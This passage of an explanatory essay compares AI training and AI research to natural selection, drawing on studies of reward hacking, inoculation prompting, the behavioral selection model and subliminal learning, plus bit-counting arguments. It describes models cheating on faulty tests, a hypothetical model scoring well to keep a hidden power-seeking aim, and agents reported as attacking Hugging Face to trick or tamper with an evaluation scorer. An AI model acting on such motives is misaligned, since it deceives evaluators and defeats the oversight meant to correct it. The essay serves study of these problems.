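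This affects which models training can produce. In the passage on goal-directed models, Ringer wrote that reinforcement learning would "obviously" exert selection pressure towards a model whose goal closely matches human approval. Another commenter doubted this because gradient descent can only move from a model to others very near it, so training can't reach a high-scoring model if every slightly different version scores badly. Ringer replied to a similar point that by selection pressure he had meant only that such a model would score well, and that whether training would find it was very much an open question.

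The same commenter thought this might matter for deception. If a model that deceives clumsily gets caught and scores very badly, training may steer it away from deception before it becomes good at it. He suggested punishing detectable lies early and heavily, though he called the idea speculative.

The lack of a population is a real difference from breeding and natural selection. The objection that training needs a path of small steps doesn't weaken the comparison, because natural selection also can't reach a distant design whose intermediate forms would die out. That objection does count against reasoning as if developers could pick the highest-scoring model from all possible models, but such reasoning misdescribes evolution too.

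### Could a capable model come to aim at the score?

In the comments on Turner's essay, a critic argued that selection for reward gives at least a strong initial reason to expect reward-seeking. Once a model understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to score best will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, because the reward almost never matches the task perfectly.

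The replicator equation gives a rough idea of how much a small mismatch could matter. If two motives earn average rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, their shares $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the model's behaviour satisfy

$$\frac{x_1(t)}{x_2(t)}=\frac{x_1(0)}{x_2(0)}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)\,t}.$$

Suppose that 5 per cent of programming problems have a faulty test, so that a model that aims at correct code earns an average reward of 0.95 and one that aims at the score earns 1. If score-seeking starts with a share of 1 per cent, it reaches an equal share after about 92 units of time. If it starts with one part in a million, it takes about 276, so making the motive 10,000 times rarer only triples the delay. With perfect tests, the ratio between the two motives would never change. The formula assumes that both motives exist from the start, and the ordinary policy gradient would amplify a rare motive much more slowly.

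Turner disputed that assumption. He argued that early in training an agent has no thoughts about reward, so an update can't strengthen them. He asked why anyone would expect the agent to think about reward rather than the blue walls of the room where it works. The critic answered that GPT-3 must have started out with no grasp of what words mean, and gradient descent gave it one. Turner replied that supervised learning supplies an exact gradient towards the right output and reinforcement learning doesn't. But he has since conceded that his argument fits language models badly, because they already know from pretraining what reward is and can have thoughts about it that training could strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

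Another defence of Turner's view is that an agent may avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. For example, training might make an agent fond of raspberries, which earn 1 point each, when there is also a blueberry worth 100 points at the end of a maze. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it care about blueberries instead, it may stay out of the maze, as a person may refuse to try an addictive drug. Critics replied that an agent that could predict this would also predict the 100 points and go for them. They added that avoidance works only if the reward and the agent's aims conflict in a few recognisable places. If an answer can nearly always score slightly higher by appealing to the grader, the agent will meet the conflict on almost every task.

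The answer also depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the same forum, reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. Some methods choose actions by predicting their consequences for reward, and a few give the model a reward figure in its input. A plain policy gradient does neither, but a language model trained with one can still read about its reward if the prompt mentions it. The prompt may also contain the tests the model has to pass.

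### Honest solutions that taught cheating

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested whether the thinking behind a good outcome matters. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model had to cheat to pass it, by writing a special case for that input.

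The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and warned that otherwise it would get no reward. With this prompt it cheated 28 per cent of the time.
2. They drew ten attempts per problem, selected honest ones and removed any cheating that remained, using another language model as judge and checking by hand. This left 146 examples, all with honest final programs.
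3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways. One version kept the prompt that encouraged cheating, and the other dropped it.

They then tested both versions on new problems of the same kind. The version that kept the prompt cheated less than before. The version trained without it cheated significantly more, although every program it had learned from was honest.

The reasoning that came before the programs probably explains this. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to write a function returning the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered building a workaround for the faulty test, then wrote a correct function. Such thoughts are an ordinary response to the instruction in the original prompt, so a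 model trained on them without that prompt learns to have them unprompted.

One possible explanation was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from hidden patterns in text written by a closely related model. To check this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Dropping the prompt raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a great deal to begin with. But in every model, dropping the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. Since the effect appeared in other models, hidden patterns can't be the whole explanation, though they may have contributed to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

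Commenters suggested why the direction differed between models. A model's cheating rate is how often it considers cheating multiplied by how often it then goes through with it, so the same honest examples could push two models in opposite directions. To take invented numbers, suppose one model considers cheating on 10 per cent of problems and goes ahead in half of those cases, so that it cheats 5 per cent of the time. If training raises the first rate to 40 per cent and lowers the second to 20, cheating rises to 8 per cent. Suppose another model already considers cheating on 80 per cent of problems and goes ahead in three quarters of those cases. If training leaves the first rate unchanged and lowers the second to 20 per cent, cheating falls from 60 per cent to 16.

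Turner, who supervised the project and suggested the idea, counts the result as a success for his account. It is a partial success, since his way of thinking about reward led to an experiment with an uncertain outcome. But the experiment supports only the claim about written thoughts, because the reasoning was part of the text the models learned to reproduce. As one commenter pointed out, strengthening a written line of thought is different from strengthening the hidden computation that produced it. The experiment also used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, covered only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and included no run with the reasoning removed. Azarbal and colleagues think it almost certain that this mechanism is not why leading models cheat today.

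They also reported that training on honest examples without the prompt led to nearly as much cheating as training on only cheating examples with the prompt. One reader objected that the comparison was unfair, because a model trained with a prompt that asks for cheating can learn to follow instructions instead of learning to cheat. Other researchers have used this effect to limit what a model learns from bad examples.

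### Asking for the cheating in advance

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) describes a method for training on examples that developers expect to contain an unwanted trait. Developers add an instruction that asks for the trait during training, then remove the instruction before the model is used. The trait then appears much less often than if the model had trained on the same examples without the instruction.

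Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction narrows the gap between the model's existing behaviour and the training examples. In supervised training, the logit of each word in an example rises at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. An example of cheating therefore has a large effect on a model that would almost never cheat. If an instruction has already raised the probability of a cheating step to 0.9, the rate is only 0.1, so the model learns less from the example. Some of what it does learn may apply only when the instruction is present.

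Instructions worked only when their meaning matched the trait, so unusual text alone was not enough. Tan and colleagues think the right words may evoke associations the model learned earlier. The separation was imperfect, and some inoculated models still gave harmful answers on rare occasions without the instruction. Inoculating a model against answering in Spanish also changed how readily it learned to write in capital letters, and they could not explain why.

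*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that produces the unwanted trait during training. The developers hold this adapter fixed while a second adapter learns the task from examples that contain both wanted and unwanted traits. The simplest version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but preserved less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. The suppression supports the idea that a model learns less of a trait when something else already supplies it.

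In Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), a model that had learned to cheat in training also misbehaved in other ways. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Adapters* reports that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for the models they release.

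Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it may cheat, but leaves the scoring rule unchanged. If this permission largely prevents cheating from spreading to other kinds of misconduct, then the reward alone can't have determined what the model learned from cheating. It's plausible that a model that cheats against its instructions becomes more inclined to break rules in general, while one that cheats with permission learns something narrower. The reduction in misconduct is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show what motive either model had.

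### Several motives can earn the highest reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine the two 2022 views. They expect training to favour whatever leads to high-scoring behaviour, as Ringer does, and they apply this to patterns of computation inside a single model, as Turner does. Each pattern influences the model's actions in some situations, and it gains influence when the actions it promotes cause training to strengthen it. Its final influence also depends on how likely it was to arise, so they compare the result to a Bayesian update in which selection acts as the evidence.

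One example is a programming agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Quite different motives could produce the behaviour that earns the most reward in training.

| Motive | How it earns a high reward in training | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something closely tied to it | The model does whatever it expects to score best | It probably keeps following whatever incentives it meets |
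| A distant aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible | The model scores well so that developers will release it with this aim intact | It tries to gain lasting power |
| A bundle of narrower aims and habits | Each one earns reward on the tasks where it applies | This depends on the bundle, and may look much like training |

The motive the developers intended is missing from the table because it earns slightly less than the highest reward. If some tests are wrong, a model motivated to write correct code loses points on them. Mallen and Shlegeris don't conclude that training will eliminate this motive, because they expect training to stop well short of the best possible behaviour. They think many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded.

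Mallen and Shlegeris list several influences that could decide between motives with equal rewards, and these favour different motives. One general motive may need fewer weights than many specialised ones, while habits are quicker to apply than reasoning about reward or power. Training might also be more likely to produce a distant aim, because there are far more possible distant aims than ways of wanting reward. Pretraining on human text, together with documents that describe how the model should behave, may make the intended motive more likely from the start. Mallen and Shlegeris don't say how much each influence matters, so their model explains why the outcome is uncertain but doesn't predict it.

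Mallen and Shlegeris do give a reason to doubt that a bundle of habits would last. When the model meets a new kind of task, it may have no suitable habit but still know what would score well, and training then strengthens the general motive to score well. Turner made a version of this argument in 2022. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, thoughts about reward could be strengthened by both tasks, while maze-solving habits are strengthened only by mazes. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, the model might need only one aim for each. Mallen and Shlegeris also mention a model trained by Anthropic researchers that cheated on programming tasks but behaved well in conversation, which shows that a motive can depend on context.

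A model's motives are therefore hard to infer from its successes, or even from its cheating. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen complains that people often treat cheating as if it revealed one particular motive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. A model that wants reward would take an interest in the scorer, but so would one that wants to appear successful or one that has acquired a habit of gaming tests.

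Developers could sometimes tell such motives apart by offering the model a choice that it would make differently depending on its motive. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test in which developers credibly promise a high reward for some harmful act. A model motivated by reward would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then train the tendency away. A model motivated to keep its influence after release would refuse, to avoid revealing its motive. A model with the intended motive would also refuse, so refusal alone wouldn't show that a model is safe.

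These experiments partly support and partly weaken the first reply to Pope. Models can earn equal reward with different motives, as the evolution analogy requires, and even a perfect grader doesn't remove the problem if it checks only outcomes. But a model's written reasoning, the instructions it reads and its earlier training all affect which motives it learns from a given reward, so the result doesn't depend only on chance. Developers can change all three without changing the reward. Mallen adds that a model's motives may also change after training, as it reflects on its aims or exchanges ideas with other models, much as culture has strongly influenced human motives alongside natural selection.

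## Do researchers form an evolutionary process around training?

Pope's main objection to the evolution analogy is that natural selection could adjust only the genes that build a learner, while gradient descent edits the learner itself. According to the second reply, this is right about training, but developers also adjust something that builds a learner, namely the recipe of code, data and rewards they use to train a model. On this view, training corresponds to what one brain learns in a lifetime, and the research loop corresponds to natural selection.

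### A slow process around a fast one

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposed this pairing in the discussion under his 2023 essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He argued that the useful comparison matches genetic evolution with the evolution of technology, and the learning of individual brains with the training of individual models. The pairing doesn't depend on the essay's main claim, that human evolution turned out well for human genes.

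Cannell thinks evolution happens wherever information gets copied, the copies vary, and some variants get copied more than others. One of his examples is the transformer, the network design behind most language models, which spread through the field because it worked. He says technology evolves with "greatly improved update operators", since engineers make better changes than copying errors do. He also thinks the technology industry as a whole optimizes for something related to its people's values, but not in any obvious way. For example, every researcher at a company might want honest models while the company keeps whichever training recipe wins the most customers.

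The pseudonymous writer gwern gives a more general account in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. It describes many systems as having a slow outer process that selects on what really matters, such as death or bankruptcy, and a fast inner process that learns from a more convenient measure. A company that learned only from whether it went bankrupt would get one bit of feedback on billions of decisions. Companies therefore rely on internal figures such as daily users, which arrive quickly but can be misleading. If a company's figures are misleading enough, bankruptcy eventually removes it.

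In 2018, DeepMind used an evolutionary process around reinforcement learning to train a population of 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. During matches, each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. After each set of matches, an outer process compared how often the agents had won and replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones, mutating the copies' internal rewards and training settings. Winning alone gave too little information to train millions of weights, but an agent that learned only from points could score many and still lose. The outer process corrected this by favouring agents whose internal rewards led to wins, roughly as natural selection favoured squirrels that liked burying nuts.

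An AI company has at least three such layers. The reward guides training from minute to minute, developers use benchmarks and other tests to choose which training recipes to keep, and the market determines whether the company can afford to continue. The market can be slow to correct mistakes. As gwern points out, a large company like the retailer Sears can take decades to fail, so a rich AI company could keep using a misleading test for years.

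According to the same essay, companies vary and go bankrupt at different rates, but they don't replicate, because a new subsidiary usually fails to inherit whatever made its parent good. Software does replicate, since anyone with the files can make a perfect copy. If the research loop is an evolutionary process, the evolving units are recipes and models, and companies are more like their habitat.

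### Where the variants come from

Developers vary the network's architecture, the mixture of training data, the design of the reward and many numerical settings. They make most of these changes for a reason, whereas mutations in DNA arise whether or not they would help. For example, a researcher who adds more mathematics to the training data expects the model to get better at mathematics.

Random seeds are an exception. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Nobody knows in advance which seed will turn out well. In the puzzle-game experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, runs at the same setting could succeed or fail. A developer who trains ten models from different seeds and releases the best one is selecting among fully blind variants.

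Changes made for a reason can also be blind to some of their effects. A researcher may change a reward to improve a model's programming ability with no idea how the change will affect its motives. The resulting variation in motives is about as undirected as a mutation.

### What decides which variants survive

In nature, the fitness criterion is the number of offspring, and no one chose it. Cannell says that natural selection has no proxy reward, because the variants that spread are the ones that get copied. The research loop has several criteria, and most are proxies. Benchmarks stand in for usefulness, and safety tests stand in for good behaviour after release. Sales come closer to what a company ultimately needs, but they arrive months later and also depend on price and advertising.

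Developers can replace a criterion when they notice that it has stopped measuring what they want, which natural selection cannot do. But many of their criteria, like outcome rewards, score only a model's behaviour, so a model can meet them without having the trait the developers want. Suppose a model lies in a safety test, so the developers discard it, change the training recipe and train another. The next model may pass because it doesn't lie, or because it lies only in situations that the test doesn't cover, and the developers would keep it in either case. How often they would keep a model that lies outside the test depends on how many models they discard and how common each kind is.

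### What passes from one model to the next

Heredity in the research loop runs through at least four channels, and they carry very different things.

| Channel | What it carries | Closest counterpart in nature |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | How to train a model, but nothing that an earlier model learned | Genes |
| Papers | Ideas, which other developers rebuild in their own code | Human culture |
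| Checkpoints (saved weights) | Almost everything the earlier model learned | None, since animals don't inherit their parents' memories |
| Text written by earlier models | Knowledge and habits that show in the text, and possibly some that don't | Teaching |

Code resembles the genome as Pope describes it, because a model that inherits only code has to learn everything again. Checkpoints and model-written text pass on what earlier models learned. Yue and colleagues, for example, trained a model on a stronger model's solutions. The more a laboratory relies on checkpoints and model-written text, the less its research loop resembles the evolution of animals whose learning is lost when they die.

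*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest measurement of heredity among models. It covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. Many models' pages name the model that the new one started from, so the researchers could draw family trees. One tree starts from a language model by IBM and contains 147 models in five generations. The IBM model had eighteen direct children, and only two of those had children of their own.

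They used each model's metadata as a stand-in for DNA. This metadata is a short structured description that lists the model's licence, languages, task and software. Models from the same family had considerably more similar metadata than models paired at random. But some traits changed often. A fine-tuned model had a different licence from its parent in 15 per cent of cases and a different task in 23 per cent.

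The 20 most common licences can be ordered so that 84 per cent of the licence changes run the same way, mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Some of these changes may have violated the parent model's licence. Languages drifted towards English, and a child model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

Two children of the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose each child independently has a 20 per cent chance of changing some trait, always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent 80 per cent of the time, while two siblings match only 68 per cent of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). If the chance of changing is 80 per cent, siblings still match 68 per cent of the time, but a child matches its parent only 20 per cent of the time. Independently changing siblings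 can therefore resemble each other more than their parent only where most of them change in the same way. Shared tools may cause some of this resemblance, because popular fine-tuning software writes part of the description automatically.

A trait can become more common among open models because developers keep making the same change, even if models with that trait have no more descendants than others. In the Price equation, this kind of change belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. So although open models resemble their relatives and differ in how many descendants they have, a trend among them isn't by itself evidence of selection.

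Laufer and colleagues compared models' descriptions, not their weights or behaviour. A fine-tuned model usually starts with an exact copy of its parent's weights, so it may inherit much more than its description shows. The study also covers only published models, so it misses the failed runs inside companies, where most of the discarding happens.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Some surprising evidence of heredity comes from subliminal learning, which Azarbal and colleagues considered as an explanation for their cheating models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on only those numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. If this happened in ordinary development, a model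 could pass on a trait that no one could find by reading the text it wrote.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile in models with public weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. A higher-rank adapter can change the model in more ways. The researchers trained a student model on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it did so in 1 per cent of answers with an adapter of rank 2, 50 per cent with rank 32 and 22 per cent with rank 256. When they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared.

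The effect also depended on the text around the question. In one case, the researchers trained the student with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of answers when the same instruction came before the question, and in about 1 per cent when the instruction called it Qwen, its real name.

This makes it unlikely that large models inherit traits mainly through hidden signals if developers train all of their weights. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose details OpenAI doesn't publish, so the result for open models may not apply to OpenAI's. Models can inherit visible traits without such special conditions. If an earlier model writes flattering answers and developers train the next one on them, the next model will learn to flatter from those examples.

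### Byrnes's objection: engineers do the designing

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that a process like this doesn't deserve the name of evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he asks how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can work out new subjects for itself as people do. He says the evolution analogy would fit only if three things were true:

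1. People write an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner algorithm.
2. The outer algorithm is the lead designer. It does most of the real design work, and people look at the result without knowing how it works.
3. The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself. It can answer a hard question without the outer algorithm running, just as a person can think about a question without first raising several generations of descendants.

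The second condition matters most. An automated search would be the lead designer if it produced a program that learned by reinforcement and planned several moves ahead, and its programmers had no idea that the program did either. A search that only adjusts the number of layers or the size of the learning steps, inside an algorithm that people wrote, would not qualify. Byrnes expects AI development to include searches like this, but he doesn't count them as evolution.

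He prefers a different comparison, in which the genome corresponds to code.

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the model |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

This table has no row for natural selection, because engineers wrote the code. As he puts it, "This is intelligent design, not evolution!" One reader proposed adding a top row that pairs genomes evolving over millions of generations with code evolving over thousands of days in an industry. With that row, the table would match Cannell's pairing. The two writers therefore agree about what training corresponds to, but disagree about whether anything in AI development corresponds to natural selection.

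Byrnes gives several reasons to expect that engineers will keep the leading role in designing learning algorithms. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and the physics of flight, and didn't breed machines over many generations. He also thinks automated search suits algorithms that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to work out, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a large cluster of computers, but it rests on a few simple principles that people can discover.

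The time each trial takes matters most for the research loop. Byrnes guesses that an early AGI would need weeks or months, perhaps over a year, to learn about the world from scratch. At that pace, programmers would study each result, form a hypothesis, test it in small experiments and then make a considered change, rather than wait for an automatic process to make one small change per run. He compares this to debugging, and it is close to the small-scale tuning that Pope described.

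His argument from efficiency is weaker. A search that has to build everything out of one kind of operation, such as multiplying matrices, may find a very roundabout way to sort a list. He expects such a program to run many times slower than one people designed, possibly by several orders of magnitude. A commenter replied that developers can choose a network design that suits their hardware and train the network to use it well. The commenter expected a slowdown of much less than ten times for any algorithm people care about.

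Byrnes has a good case that developers design learning algorithms rather than stumble on them. But his test concerns how well people understand the algorithm, while the evolution analogy is about the trained model's goals. An engineer can understand every line of a policy-gradient program and still not know whether the resulting model's goal is to write correct code or to pass the tests. Developers who choose between two such models by their scores are selecting without knowing those goals. Byrnes doesn't present his conclusion as reassuring either, since he says he has no idea which way of building AGI would be easier to make safe and that both involve very difficult problems.

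### Has automated search ever found a learning algorithm?

Byrnes supported his forecast by claiming that every learning algorithm his readers had heard of had come from people rather than from an automated search over possible algorithms.

One commenter called the post a straw man and named several lines of work it ignored. Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Jeff Clune's programme of "AI-generating algorithms", also from 2019, would automate the search for network designs, learning algorithms and training environments. If the bitter lesson applies to AI research itself, general methods will replace hand-made learning algorithms, as they replaced hand-made chess rules.

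Byrnes answered that Sutton's lesson is about knowledge of the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, and that all of its successes are learning algorithms that people wrote. He counts the transformer, which people invented, as a typical advance. Both sides could point to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. People wrote its learning algorithm, except perhaps some settings, but its training involved an evolving population of agents.

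The best counterexample in 2021 was a study by Co-Reyes and colleagues, who used evolutionary search to find new loss functions for reinforcement learning. One search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a classic method that corrects an earlier prediction with a later one. Byrnes calculated that the search supplied at most 104 bits, enough to pick one formula out of about $2\times10^{31}$. Humans had written the thousands of lines of code around that formula, and the researchers had designed the search so that it could express known methods. They could also read the winning formulas and explain why they made sense.

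The claim about history has since become hard to defend. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues had a population of agents play many video games. Each agent adjusted its own network towards targets set by a second network, which served as the learning rule. The researchers then trained the second network so that agents that followed it would earn more reward. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games and outperformed several leading methods on tasks that weren't used to discover it.

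This comes much closer to Byrnes's second condition than the earlier work did. The rule is a neural network, so nobody can read it as a formula. People still chose the games, the kinds of prediction an agent makes and the way it moves towards its targets. The search also used gradients, where natural selection uses mutation, and it concerned agents in games and simulated worlds, not language models.

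*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes a more literally evolutionary system. A language model reads earlier programs along with their scores and proposes changes to the code. An automatic test scores the new versions, and the best ones become parents of the next round. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which shortened their training by about 1 per cent but did not improve what they learned from it. The search uses mutation and selection, but it meets Byrnes's test for evolution less well than the *Nature* result does, because its output was ordinary code that engineers could read.

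Language models may provide an older counterexample. Several commenters pointed to GPT-3's in-context learning from a few examples in its prompt. No one programmed that ability, so gradient descent on text had produced a kind of learning algorithm. Byrnes conceded in an added note that one could say this, but he doubted that such learning would be enough for AGI without further changes to the weights. This example supports the comparison between training and evolution more than it supports the second reply, because the ability came from the training loop, not the research loop.

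### What changes when models do the research

If AI systems take over the research loop, both the supply of variants and the choice among them may change. Anthropic's own figures suggest that they have begun to take it over. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

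OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security, a person had to step in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

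An independent check by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, was less favourable. They gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Writing code and running experiments produce variants, while deciding which questions are worth asking and which results to believe is closer to selection. This evidence suggests that people still do much of that selection.

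Automated researchers could make the loop more like design. A language model trained on the literature can give reasons for the changes it proposes, so its proposals are far from random. It can also examine failures that a busy person would skip. AlphaEvolve's mutations are informed in this way, which is largely why it can work with far fewer trials than natural selection.

At the same time, developers may accept changes more blindly. Suppose a researcher has time to study ten results a week. If her team produces 20, she can understand half of them before anyone decides what to keep. If agents produce 1,000, she can study 1 per cent, and the team will choose among the rest by score alone, even if every change is readable. Whether the loop counts as design then depends on who works out why a change succeeded and, if another model supplies the explanation, on whether people can rely on it.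 The Hugging Face attack is a reason not to assume that agents will report honestly on scores they have a stake in.

A model that leads research can choose the data, write the training examples and design the rewards for its successor. Natural selection has no equivalent, because animals don't write their offspring's genes. If the model slightly prefers, say, long answers or its own way of reasoning, it can build that preference into the next model even if doing so doesn't improve the score. In the Price equation, this would again be transmission, not selection. Subliminal learning is a small example, because the student models acquired a love of wolves without being selected for it.

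## How much can each loop shape a model?

In both the training loop and the research loop, how much selection can shape a model depends on how much information its choices carry, which we can measure in bits. One bit halves a range of options, so choosing the better of two training runs conveys one bit and choosing the best of four conveys two. Picking one run out of $N$ conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 runs. That is enough to find a trait that one run in a thousand has by chance. Finding a one-in-a-million trait would take about 20 bits, or about a million runs.

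### Counting the bits

Reinforcement learning makes many more choices, but each one carries little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward conveys on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Toby Ord notes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, and is lower when the result is easier to predict. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts. Each success is a surprise and conveys 6.6 bits, but each of the far more common failures conveys only 0.014. The average is about 0.08 bits, so a million such attempts carry up to about 80,000.

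Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that made 5.3 million attempts in training and so received at most 5.3 million bits. Ord estimates that pretraining supplies roughly 3 bits per token for most of a run, or 30 trillion bits over 10 trillion tokens. A long reasoning attempt may use 10,000 tokens or more and supply at most one bit.

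Motoo Kimura made a similar calculation for natural selection in *Natural Selection as the Process of Accumulating Genetic Information in Adaptive Evolution* (1961), where he measured the information in the spread of a gene variant. When selection takes a variant from one gene copy in a thousand to all of them, it conveys $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, as much as picking the best of 1,000 runs. He estimated that selection had accumulated about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

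David MacKay (2003), in chapter 19 of *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, showed that the rate depends heavily on whether organisms reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome is a string of $G$ bits, fitness is the number of bits in the right state, and the less fit half of each generation dies. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, it can gain on the order of $\sqrt G$ bits, or about 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits, because sex can combine useful variants from different individuals in the same descendants.

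| Process | Bits (upper limit or estimate) |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of 1,000 training runs | 10 |
| A million pass-or-fail attempts, 1 per cent of them successful | 80,000 |
| The reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million |
| Natural selection since the Cambrian, according to Kimura | about 100 million |
| Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens | about 30 trillion |

A laboratory can also combine useful changes. If it used its 1,000 runs for 500 comparisons, each testing one change against the existing recipe, it could put all the winning changes into the next recipe and get up to 500 bits instead of 10. This works only if the changes still help when combined. Even then, the research loop would need many years of such comparisons to get as many bits as a single large reinforcement learning run.

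### A few bits can change a model a great deal

The number of bits limits how precisely selection can specify a change, but even a change specified in few bits can have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model with 7.6 billion weights but trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training all the weights raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 55.2 per cent. Training the 13 numbers raised it to 50.1 per cent, about two thirds of that gain. The researchers caution that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case the training mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

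*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Beren, 2026) offers an explanation for such results. Most of the bits in pretraining concern details that have little to do with any given task, such as the exact wording of a sentence. A reward conveys very little information, but all of it is about success at the task. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model noticeably in as few as ten steps if the pretrained model is already close to the rewarded behavior. Beren calls the argument speculative, but it fits the finding that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing abilities.

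Beren also assumes that the reward measures exactly what developers want. If it doesn't, the few bits it provides will train the model just as precisely towards the wrong goal. A reward also provides no information to distinguish motives that always earn the same score. If two motives earn different rewards only on the 5 per cent of problems with faulty tests, at most one attempt in twenty can favour one over the other, and a million attempts provide at most 50,000 bits about the difference.

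The limit of one bit per attempt comes from scoring only the final result as pass or fail, not from reinforcement learning itself, a point by Susan Zhang that Hernandez (2025) quotes in a collection of researchers' objections to the argument from bits. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect of pass-or-fail scoring on a task where a model draws a box around an object in a photograph. With a graded reward for how well the box fitted, about 39 per cent of the boxes met a strict standard of 90 per cent overlap. A related method that rewarded any box with at least 50 per cent overlap met that standard only 2 per cent of the time, because a barely acceptable box earned the same reward as a nearly perfect one.

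Feedback on each token can supply even more information. *SRPO* (2026) claims that methods using such feedback reach the same performance with 10 to 100 times fewer updates. But that feedback comes from another prediction of what each token should be, which makes the training more like imitation and less like selection by results.

### What researchers learn besides the score

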